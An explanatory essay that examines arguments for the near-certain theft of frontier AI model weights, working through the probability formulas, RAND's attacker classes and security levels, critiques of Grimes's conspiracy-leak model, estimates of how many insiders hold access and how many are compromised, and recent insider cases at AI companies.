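# Cumulative-probability arguments for AI weight theft: employees, copies and years

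## The argument and the events it might be about

Cumulative-probability arguments for AI weight theft hold that someone will almost certainly steal the weights of a frontier AI model, because many small chances add up to a large one. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and frontier models are the most capable models of their time. Any one employee of an AI lab is unlikely to hand the weights to a foreign intelligence service, any one copy is unlikely to leak, and any one year will probably pass without a theft. But a lab has thousands of employees, many copies of the weights and years of exposure.

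Model weights are valuable to a thief because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US policy research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also cites an estimate that, once the weights exist, producing about 750 words costs less than half a cent. A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away the model's safeguards.

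### Weights, copies, sites and insiders

A theft is complete when the attacker has a usable full set of a model's weights. Bribing an employee or breaching a network is not enough. The files run to terabytes, so copying them out is easier to notice than copying out a document.

A lab's weights exist in more than one place. The lab's machines load the full set into memory to answer requests, and each set loaded for this purpose is a running copy. A site is a data centre or cloud region that holds weights under one set of physical and administrative controls, and a lab may have thousands of running copies at one site. RAND distinguishes five settings that need protection: training, research on trained models, the lab's own internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises.

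An insider is a person with authorised access to systems that hold or process weights, at the lab or at a partner. A compromised insider works for an outside party, whether willingly, for money or under pressure. An insider's access can range from reading the weight files directly to only sending the model questions through an internal tool.

The worked examples use an imaginary lab. It has 5,000 staff, 1,000 of whom have some access to weights, and it runs 10,000 copies of its leading model across 10 sites. All of these figures are invented.

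### Three versions of the argument

The argument seems to have no standard published statement. Parts of it appear in interviews, forecasts and security reports, and it can be based on the number of employees, copies or years.

The per-employee version is the most clearly stated. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Nevo, who led the RAND work on weight security, imagines the chief executive of a frontier lab who has 50 employees and is 98% confident in each of them not to steal the weights. If all 50 can read the weights in full, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36% (Nevo says 37%), so the chance of a leak is almost two-thirds. Nevo thinks 98% is generous, because someone might bribe or extort an employee or appeal to an ideology, and he doubts that any chief executive knows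 50 people that well.

Nevo also rightly calls the estimate "somewhat simplistic". The 2% is illustrative rather than measured, and it has no stated period, so it could be the chance over a year or over a career. The multiplication also assumes that each person's conduct is independent of everyone else's. Nevo uses the calculation for the modest purpose of persuading labs to cut the number of people with full read access. At the time, he estimated that hundreds of people had access even at the labs that took security most seriously.

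Others say recruitment is common but don't give a rate. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in Situational Awareness that urges much tighter lab security, claims that planting spies and seducing or threatening employees "happens effectively at large scales". It also acknowledges that such operations are less public than hacking, so readers have little evidence for estimating the per-person chance.

In the version of the argument about copies, every running copy is one more thing to steal. If each of the imagined lab's 10,000 copies independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. This calculation does not seem to appear in the published literature. The closest match is a warning from RAND, which lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among its attack routes and advises labs to centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored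 systems. That warning is about stray copies in less secure places, such as a laptop, so it gives little support for counting each of thousands of identical copies behind the same controls as a separate risk.

The per-year version counts time, or attempts over time. Its natural unit is the annual rate, the expected number of completed thefts per year at a given moment. A steady 10% chance each year gives a 65% chance of at least one theft over a decade. RAND's feasibility scores for each kind of attack apply to a single operation. RAND notes that if many attempts are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher, but it does not say by how much.

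Dean (2025) gives a number for a single attempt in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, which imagines AI development through 2027. Dean counts a lab as secure against a class of attacker if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attempt to steal frontier weights in under two months. A lab that only just met that standard would fail to stop one attempt in twenty on average, and 14 independent attempts would make at least one success more likely than not.

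### Attackers and security levels

All these sums need a chance per person, copy or attempt, and that chance depends heavily on who is attacking. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, to match each one. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, which in condensed form are:

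| Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far fewer resources but real access | SL3: can likely thwart them |
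| OC4: standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: can likely thwart most |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly thwart most |

RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment. SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. The per-employee version of the argument is therefore strongest against a lab that has not reached SL3.

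RAND doesn't assign probabilities to its security levels; Dean added the 95% himself. RAND also uses weaker wording for the highest level, claiming only that an SL5 system "could plausibly" withstand attack. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) keep that hedge in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, their first attempt at a detailed standard.

A separate case for expecting theft does not depend on adding up small probabilities. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo writes that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. If so, the danger from such a state comes from one attacker with a good chance of success, and the number of employees or copies matters less. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo reports that some experts thought standard industry practice would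 stop even the most capable states, while others thought nothing physically possible would. He rejects the first view based on the evidence and thinks the second is overstated, because countries are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them.

### Four events

"The weights will be stolen" can refer to at least four events:

- **A compromised insider.** At least one insider at the lab is working for an outside party.
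- **Loss of the leader.** Someone completes a theft of a particular, named model while that model is still ahead of its rivals.
- **Any theft, ever.** Someone, at some time, completes a theft of some model.
- **Theft by a given state.** One particular government completes a theft of some model.

Theft of the leading model's weights and theft by a particular state are both cases of weights ever being stolen, so neither can be more probable than that. Having a compromised insider is a separate event, because the insider may pass on something other than weights, or nothing, and hackers may steal weights without an insider's help. Human intelligence is only one of the nine categories of attack in RAND's catalogue.

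The imagined lab can be nearly certain to have a compromised insider within a year, yet unlikely to lose its leading model to one. Suppose the model stays ahead for a year, and each of the 1,000 people with access has a 0.5% chance of being a compromised insider during that year. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one compromised insider is 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%. Now suppose a compromised insider has a 1% chance of completing a theft of the model before a rival overtakes it. Each person with access then has a 0.005% chance of stealing it in that time, and the probability that at least one of the 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.99995^1000, or 4.9%.

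The 1% is made up, like the rest, and the result depends heavily on it. At 20%, the chance of losing the leader would be 63%. Knowing the headcount doesn't help us choose between 1% and 20%.

Public claims do shift from one event to another. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both labs. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he went on to warn that this access lets Beijing steal models at any time. The 90% is one former employee's judgement about compromised insiders. Someone could accept it and still think a completed theft unlikely, because it includes no estimate of what those spies can steal.

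Dean distinguishes the events more clearly. His forecast assumes that 0.5% to 1% of the leading US company's privileged employees are compromised, but he defines those employees by their access to algorithmic secrets (recent research findings about how to build models), and they leak those secrets. He compares a kilobyte of secrets a month, which a person could memorise, with two terabytes of weights. The theft of weights is a separate event in his scenario, in which China takes the most advanced US model in early 2027. This would be both loss of the leader and theft by a given state.

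Dean also reports that a poll showed a strong consensus that a state actor would steal a frontier US model before 2030, which he takes as a sign that current security falls far short. The question covers theft of any frontier US model by any capable state over several years, which is much more likely than the specific theft in his scenario. He polled attendees at AI security workshops, who may be more worried than other security professionals.

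If the event is any theft, ever, then on a loose reading it has already happened. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two cases are a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. An employee of one of Mistral's clients put the Mistral model online, and the company's chief executive jokingly suggested that the uploader add an attribution. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo sets both cases aside because neither company was guarding its model closely. There is still no publicly confirmed theft of a closely guarded frontier model. If the event includes leaks like these, and thefts of models long since surpassed, it can be close to certain without being much of a worry.

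Which event deserves attention depends on what one fears. Nevo grants that the arrival of better models matters if the concern is competition between countries, though he thinks a theft might still give the thief years of advantage. His main worry is that someone will use a stolen model to do something terrible, and that risk hardly depends on whether the lab has a better model a few months later. The exposure window, the period in which stealing a given model would still be worth something to the thief, is therefore longer for him than for someone who cares only about who is ahead.

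The choice of event also affects what a lab should do, because tighter security has drawbacks. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, points out that a company that dramatically tightens security on its own, for example by cutting the number of employees with access to weights, will slow its research and products. If a compromised insider is nearly certain but a completed theft is not, tighter security is still useful, because limiting what each insider can do keeps a compromise from leading to a theft. A lab that believed theft itself was nearly certain would have more reason to spend the money on preparing for the aftermath.

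## How small probabilities add up

The versions of the argument about employees, copies and years all use the same formula. If a lab has n employees and each has a probability p of stealing the weights this year, the easiest way to find the chance of at least one theft is to work out the chance that nobody steals them and subtract it from 1.

### The formula

1. One employee refrains from stealing with probability 1 − p.
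2. If the employees' choices are independent, the chance that two of them both refrain is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that all n refrain is (1 − p)^n.
3. Either nobody steals the weights or at least one person does, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is small, the chance of at least one theft is about 1 − e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 1 − p is −p − p²/2 − p³/3 − …, and for small p every term after the first is negligible. So (1 − p)^n, which equals e^(n ln(1 − p)), is very close to e^(−np). For Nevo's 50 employees at 2% each, the exact formula gives a 63.6% chance of a leak and the approximation gives 63.2%.

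The approximation depends on n and p only through their product, np. Fifty people with a 1% chance each, 500 with a 0.1% chance and 5,000 with a 0.01% chance all give a cumulative probability of about 39%. A large headcount therefore doesn't establish a high risk without an estimate of p. If employees' chances differ, the sum of their individual chances replaces np, so ten people at 5% each add about as much risk as 5,000 people at 0.01% each.

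The product np is the expected number of thefts, meaning the average number per year if the same year could be repeated many times. It can be greater than 1, so it is not a probability. If np is 5, the lab should expect five thefts a year, and the chance of at least one is 99.3%. If np is 0.05, the chance of at least one is 4.9%, which is nearly equal to np. The difference between the two grows as np increases. If np is 1, the chance of no theft is 37%, the chance of exactly one is also 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%, so an expected number of 1 does not guarantee a theft.

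The average is np even if the employees' choices are not independent. Only the step from that average to a probability needs independence.

### How small is "small"?

Suppose that each of the imagined lab's 5,000 staff has the same chance of stealing the weights in a given year:

| Chance per employee per year | Expected thefts per year | Chance of at least one theft in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 5 | 99.3% |
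| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.05 | 4.9% |

All three chances are small in the ordinary sense. Someone who says that any one employee is unlikely to steal the weights could mean any of them, but the outcomes range from near-certain theft to probably no theft. The conclusion therefore depends on the order of magnitude of p, which the word "small" doesn't specify.

Mistakes about the headcount affect the result much less. If the lab had 10,000 staff instead of 5,000, the figure in the bottom row would rise from 4.9% to 9.5%. A lab also knows roughly how many people it employs, whereas hardly anyone could say whether a typical engineer's chance of stealing the weights this year is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

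One way to test a claim of near-certainty is to run the formula backwards and see what p it requires. If P is the claimed chance of at least one theft, then p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n), which is about −ln(1 − P)/n. For 5,000 employees over one year:

- a 50% chance of theft requires p to be about 0.014%, or 1 in 7,200
- a 95% chance requires about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700
- a 99% chance requires about 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100.

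If only the 1,000 people with some access to the weights can steal them, a 95% chance of theft within the year requires each of them to have a 0.3% chance of stealing them, or about 1 in 330. Someone who is 95% sure of a theft is committed to a figure like this, and it is reasonable to ask them to justify it.

A year without a theft doesn't rule such figures out. If p were 0.06%, a lab with 5,000 staff would still have a 5% chance of having no thefts that year. Five such years in a row would be strong evidence against that value of p, but only if the lab could be confident that it would have noticed a theft.

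A 5% chance of at least one theft corresponds to an expected number of about 0.05 thefts, and a 95% chance corresponds to about 3. The second number is only about 58 times the first, so overestimating p by that factor can make an unlikely theft look nearly certain.

### An attempt to measure the rate

Measurements of p are hard to find. One widely reported attempt at something similar comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, set out to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would have leaked long ago. Grimes, a physicist working in cancer research, modelled the chance L that a secret comes out within t years as

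L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

N is the number of people keeping the secret, and p is each person's chance of revealing it in a year, deliberately or by accident. The model assumes that leaks are independent and that one leak is enough to expose the secret. It leaves out discovery by outsiders.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. In 1972, Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service was withholding penicillin from Black men with syphilis. In 1998, Frederic Whitehurst made public the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. In 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and solved for p.

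| Secret | People involved | Years until exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Each estimate of p rests on a single exposure and is close to 0.69 divided by the person-years of secrecy (the number of people times the number of years). The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2 and comes from the 50% assumption. On these figures, PRISM had 180,000 person-years of secrecy and the FBI scandal had 3,000, so the FBI estimate of p is about 60 times as large. The method uses no other information about how likely people are to talk, so doubling the headcount would roughly halve the estimate.

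Grimes knew his headcounts were rough and deliberately chose high ones, because a higher headcount gives a lower p, which makes a secret look easier to keep. He then applied the lowest of the three rates to popular conspiracy theories. The model gives a 95% chance that a faked moon landing would have been exposed within 3.7 years if all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known about it.

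Grimes also used his formula to calculate that a conspiracy could have at most 2,521 members if its chance of exposure over five years was to stay below 5%. The University of Oxford's press summary, *Too many minions spoil the plot*, reported this as the maximum "for a plot to last five years". But by Grimes's numbers, a conspiracy of that size has a 95% chance of lasting five years. The limit is so low because he allowed only a 5% chance of exposure, while the summary reads as though any larger plot would fail.

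### Two mathematical errors

Critics found a mistake within days. Grimes had also modelled conspiracies whose members die off, and in his graph the cumulative chance of exposure for 5,000 ageing conspirators rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell. A cumulative chance can't fall, because exposure can't be undone. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader comment on the journal's website, compared the curves to dead patients coming back to life.

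This happened because Grimes had put a changing number of people into a formula that assumes a constant one. He acknowledged the point the same day, and in a published *Correction* (2016) he replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time. His main results stood because they assumed a constant number of people. An estimate for a lab whose staff grows or shrinks should likewise add up the expected number of thefts for each year, then convert the total into a probability.

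The correction left another error in place. In the exponent, φ should be the expected number of leaks per year, Np, but Grimes used the probability of at least one leak in a year, 1 − (1 − p)^N, which can never exceed 1. *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on the Dutch sceptics' website Kloptdatwel, points this out in a footnote and adds that the error hardly matters when Np is small.

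The error in Grimes's formula matters a lot for very large groups. Because the formula keeps φ below 1, it implies that no conspiracy, whatever its size, can reach a 95% chance of exposure in less than about three years. For a cancer cure suppressed by 714,000 drug-company employees, it gives 3.17 years to reach 95%, while the correct formula gives just over one year.

The same error makes the answer depend on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, kept the formula but counted in weeks, scaling the yearly rate down to a weekly one. By this method, a conspiracy of 886,640 drug-company employees reached a 95% chance of exposure in 45 weeks. Counting in years would have given about three years for the same people. The weekly answer is nearly right because the expected number of leaks in a single week is small enough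 to be almost equal to the probability of at least one leak.

Both errors made large or shrinking conspiracies look safer than the model's own assumptions imply. Correcting them strengthens Grimes's case against a secret shared by hundreds of thousands of people, provided that p is roughly right.

### Doubts about the data

The rate itself is much less certain. Later in the thread nmrqip opened, the writer Martin Robbins pointed out that the FBI estimate is more than 50 times the other two, and said that nobody could get a general value of p from so little data. Another commenter, Richard Tol, thought there were too few observations to support any conclusion. The paper's handling editor, Chris Bauch, answered that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

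Bauch's defence is somewhat persuasive for Grimes's original purpose. If the lowest plausible rate is enough to expose a secret held by 400,000 people, it doesn't matter much how much higher the true rate is. But the defence doesn't help anyone who needs to know p for a group of 1,000, where the lowest and highest rates lead to opposite conclusions.

The lowest estimate is also doubtful as a true lower limit. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the sample includes no successfully kept secrets. The philosopher Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes the same objection and adds that nobody can count the missing cases. Leaving them out tends to make p too high. Grimes accepted that this bias was possible but thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it.

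The headcounts, however, bias the estimates strongly downward. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff, but Robbins suggests that only hundreds or even tens of people may have known about the programme. If 300 people knew, Grimes's method gives a p of 409 in a million instead of 4.09 in a million, which would make the PRISM estimate the highest of the three instead of the lowest.

Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that his employer was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information before Snowden did. Their disclosures had little effect, and Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded because he had proof. If so, it took six years for proof to come out, but people had talked well before that. This is another reason to think that the PRISM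 estimate understates the rate of leaking.

Hagen's complaint about dates matters less. Grimes started the clock for Tuskegee in 1947, when penicillin was available and the doctors withheld it, but Hagen argues that the study deceived its subjects from the beginning, in 1932. Using 40 years instead of 25 lowers the Tuskegee estimate from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million, which is a small change compared with the hundredfold uncertainty about who knew of PRISM.

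### From leaked secrets to stolen weights

Some readers quickly applied the model to information security. In the comments on *The Mathematics of Conspiracy*, a March 2016 post on the blog Schneier on Security, one reader suggested using it to estimate the chance of a severe breach. Another wrote that because more than 1,000 people have access to patient data in Britain's National Health Service, "you can kiss confidentiality good bye". But at Grimes's lowest rate, a group of 1,000 has only a 0.4% chance of a leak in a given year. The blog's author later added a link to an essay debunking the research.

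The imagined lab also has 1,000 people with some access to weights. Over five years, Grimes's lowest rate gives an expected 0.02 leaks, or a 2% chance of at least one. His highest rate gives an expected 1.2 leaks and a 71% chance (66% in his version of the formula, because of the error in φ). With 2,500 people, the chance would range from 5% to 95%. Although both rates come from the same paper and method, they are too far apart to show whether a leak is very unlikely or almost certain.

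A lab can limit how many people are able to take its weights more easily than the conspiracies Grimes considered could limit how many people knew about them. Critics argued that an organisation can divide up a secret so that few of its staff know all of it. Grimes replied in 2021 that this fails for scientific conspiracies, because outside researchers check one another's claims and would find the fraud. Outside researchers have no comparable need to see a lab's weight files, so a lab can keep the number of people who could take them far below its total staff.

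Even a reliable version of Grimes's rate would measure the wrong thing, because he models public exposure and a theft of weights may be covert. A person can reveal a secret by accident in a single conversation, but can't disclose terabytes of weights that way. The motives also differ. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst were whistleblowers who wanted the public to know what their institutions were doing, while someone who sells weights to a foreign government wants to keep the sale secret. A lab could have many employees who would go to a journalist about misconduct and very few who would work for a foreign intelligence service, or the reverse.

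Grimes could study only conspiracies that had been exposed, which tends to make his estimated rate of exposure too high. Counting known thefts of weights would tend to give too low a rate of theft, because the count would miss thieves who were never caught.

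## Counting the employees who could take the weights

The headcount in these calculations should be the number of people who could take the weights. No lab seems to publish that number. Outside estimates range from hundreds of people at one lab to about 1,000, and some experts think the right number is a few dozen at most. Much of the difference comes from how each person defines access.

### From total staff to readers of raw weights

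The leading AI companies have quickly added thousands of employees, Mint reported in October 2026. Many of those employees can see sensitive information without being able to take a model. NDTV reported that OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that the repository doesn't contain model weights, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

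Weights are easier to keep from staff than research findings. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, a lab can centralise its weights on secured servers, but its research insights exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. OpenAI tells employees to wipe their whiteboards in case someone has recruited the kitchen or cleaning staff. Dean thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might buy important insights. Cleaners therefore belong in a count of people who could steal research secrets, but hardly any of them could take terabytes of weights.

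Dean assumes that around 1,000 employees at a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic could interact with the weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. He gives no source for the figure. It is probably a round guess, because he also uses about 1,000 for the number of employees with broad access to research insights and for the size of the leading US company's team in 2024.

A researcher may be able to run experiments on the weights through an internal tool but have no way to open the files. Nevo estimated in 2024 that hundreds of people had full read access to the weights themselves, even at the most careful labs.

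Experts disagree about how small this group needs to be. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab aggressively cuts the number of people with authorised access, for example to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND doesn't report how many people held each view.

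Better software could settle part of this disagreement. RAND says most work with weights doesn't require flexible read access to the full set. From SL3 upwards, it recommends that authorised users reach the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult, which it thinks would significantly ease the trade-off between security and productivity. A lab could then have 1,000 researchers working on a model and only 50 people able to read its files. A determined insider among the other 950 might still get past the interface, but stealing the weights would be much harder.

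Fewer authorised people also means fewer accounts for outsiders to hijack. The security firm Hacktron AI told reporters that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems, including the main code repository. A lab can't use the same probability for hacking and spying, because stealing an employee's login is very different from persuading them to betray their employer.

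### Do partners' employees count?

A lab's payroll doesn't include people at the companies that run its data centres. Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued publicly with an Anthropic employee over whether these people are insiders. They were discussing version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments.

In that version, Anthropic committed to protecting certain models strongly against most attempts to steal their weights, including attempts by corporate espionage teams, criminal groups and some of its own employees. The commitment excluded insiders working for a state and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who had access to systems that process weights or could request it for a limited time. It therefore did not cover the employees best placed to take the weights.

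Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models in their data centres. Habryka argued that, with an executive's approval, a corporate espionage team at one of these companies could get almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold the weights. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, so he thought the promise must cover teams at these companies.

The Anthropic employee replied that anyone with authorised access is an insider, whoever employs them, so the exclusion would cover the cloud companies' staff. The employee considered this a natural category because it is hard to defend against anyone with authorised access, and because a lab has its own reasons to keep that group small and vetted. Habryka answered that the policy's "insiders" were clearly Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He said nobody he had met outside the company found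 the wider reading natural.

Habryka understood the wider definition to include 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had assumed a narrower one that included 50 to 100. Anthropic has not confirmed either range.

They disagreed less about the danger. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Some critics thought even that was far too high, since the theft would be a felony and could ruin the company. The Anthropic employee was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and offered to push for clearer wording. Habryka thought it reasonable for Anthropic not to defend against its cloud partners, as long as it said so. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a comprehensive rewrite built around safety roadmaps and risk reports.

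It makes sense to use the wider definition when estimating the chance of theft, whatever Anthropic meant, because a technician who can copy the weights is a risk regardless of employer. But Habryka's scenario requires a decision by the leaders of one of three companies, and hiring another thousand data-centre staff wouldn't make that decision more likely.

### Estimating the rate of compromise

The other number in the formula is each person's chance of being a compromised insider. Dean starts from 0.5%, which he says roughly matches the rate of spies among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project. That would mean about five spies. He expects the rate at the leading US company to peak at 1% in 2026, as governments pay more attention to AI.

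These rates apply to people who know research secrets, defined by Dean as people with authorised access to more than 10% of the most useful 20 kilobytes of sensitive information from the past month. He expects about 2,000 people to have roughly this kind of access through 2026, so a 1% rate would mean about 20 compromised employees at one company. Some people with this access may also be able to read weights, but the rate for weights could be lower among them because a person willing to repeat what they remember might refuse to copy files from a monitored system.

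The estimated rate of spying depends heavily on which employees are counted. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and five spies among 100,000 would be a rate of 0.005%, a hundredth of Dean's figure. His choice to count only the top 1,000 is defensible, because a physicist had far more to offer Soviet intelligence than a construction worker did. But the choice could be circular, because historians may regard some employees as important partly because they turned out to be spies.

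The Manhattan Project is also only one case, and an unusual one. The Soviet Union was an American ally at the time, and some of the spies volunteered because they sympathised with it. But other spies may never have been identified. The public learned only in the 1990s that Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

Espionage cases among Americans with security clearances suggest a much lower rate. Roughly four million people hold clearances, and prosecutors usually charge a handful of them with espionage in a year. Four cases a year would be one per million holders.

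This can't be compared directly with Dean's 0.5%, which is the share of employees compromised at a given moment. To convert between them, we have to assume how long spies remain in place. RAND cites Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba within the US intelligence community for well over a decade. If the average were ten years, four new spies a year would mean 40 at any one time, or 0.001% of clearance holders. If the authorities caught only one spy in ten, the true share would be 0.01%, still a fiftieth of Dean's starting figure.

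Even 0.01% may be too low for an AI lab. Many clearance holders know nothing that a foreign government would pay much for, so including them lowers the rate. Clearance holders have also passed government background checks, which most lab employees have not. Prosecutions leave out people whose employers quietly dismissed them, as well as spies whom nobody has caught. The assumption that the authorities catch one in ten is a guess meant to allow for this.

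Recruitment may also be easier than people expect. RAND notes that a recruiter can pretend to work for someone else and tailor the story to the target. An employee who thinks the lab is too secretive might hear from a supposed transparency campaigner, and one who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear from someone who claims to want to slow it down. A recruiter can also ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to expose the employee unless the favours continue. Either method could compromise an employee who would never knowingly help a foreign government.

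Some spies are already working for an outside party when the lab hires them. RAND says that capable states train people to be strong candidates for sensitive jobs, and can do so long before they choose a target, because many employers look for similar qualifications. Labs that hire quickly have less time to spot such people. Hiring checks won't catch anyone a state recruits later.

The table gives the chance of at least one compromised insider for each headcount and rate, assuming independence. The 0.05% column uses a tenth of Dean's starting rate.

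| People who could take the weights | At 0.5% each | At 0.05% each | At 0.01% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 63% | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

A compromised insider is close to certain only with the largest group and the highest rate. Dean's forecast includes a case in the middle of the first column, an imagined lab in 2027 that has cut the number of employees with access to its latest research secrets to 200. He thinks at least one spy or coerced person would probably remain among them, based partly on a poll of people at AI security workshops. The 63% in the table fits that judgement but doesn't independently support it, because the 0.5% rate is also Dean's.

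The table also helps assess claims like that of Jacob Coxon, who was 90% sure that Chinese spies were inside OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab with 5,000 employees has a 90% chance of employing at least one spy if each employee has only about a 0.046% chance of being one. At the same rate, there is about a 2.3% chance that at least one of 50 people with raw access to the weights is a spy. A lab can therefore be very likely to employ a spy but unlikely to have one among the people who can read its weights.

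That comparison assumes people with raw access are no more likely to be spies than anyone else, which may be wrong. A lab can vet 50 people more carefully than 5,000, but a foreign intelligence service will also try harder to recruit those 50. Dean assumes these two effects roughly cancel out as a lab restricts access.

Cutting the number of employees with access might not reduce the risk from a determined state. Suppose an intelligence service knows which employees have access and can make 20 serious approaches in a year, each with a 5% chance of success. It then has a 64% chance of recruiting at least one of them, whether the lab has 1,000 such people or 50. Cutting access would help only if it made those people harder to identify, or if the lab used the opportunity to protect them better. The per-employee formula leaves this out because it treats each person's rate as fixed, when the rate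 also depends on how many people the attacker can approach.

### Recent insider cases

Recent cases show that insiders at AI companies do take confidential material, but they provide little evidence about weights. The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. From May 2022, he spent about a year uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Some reports put the number at more than 500 files and others at more than 1,000, but none of the trade secrets these reports describe were model weights.

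In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

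Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. In his order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and in September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

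Press reports don't always reflect the August ruling. In later coverage of security at OpenAI, NDTV said Ding stole on China's behalf and Mint said he gave the material to China. Someone compiling a rate of state espionage from news reports would probably count him, although the court found the evidence for that insufficient.

Ding may not have been a compromised insider when he began uploading files. His reported talks with a Chinese start-up about becoming its chief technology officer date from around June 2022, shortly after the first uploads, and he later founded his own company in China. The rate of compromise leaves out insiders who steal for personal gain without being recruited, so a full estimate of insider theft should add them.

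Companies have also accused former employees of taking files to rivals in the same country. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who left for OpenAI. Mint compares xAI's claim to those in litigation between Apple and OpenAI over employees who allegedly took confidential files to their new jobs. These civil claims by competitors aren't evidence of state espionage, and they don't establish that the employees took anything.

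On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized audio recorder behind a television in a conference room where executives met government officials. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting oral communications. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

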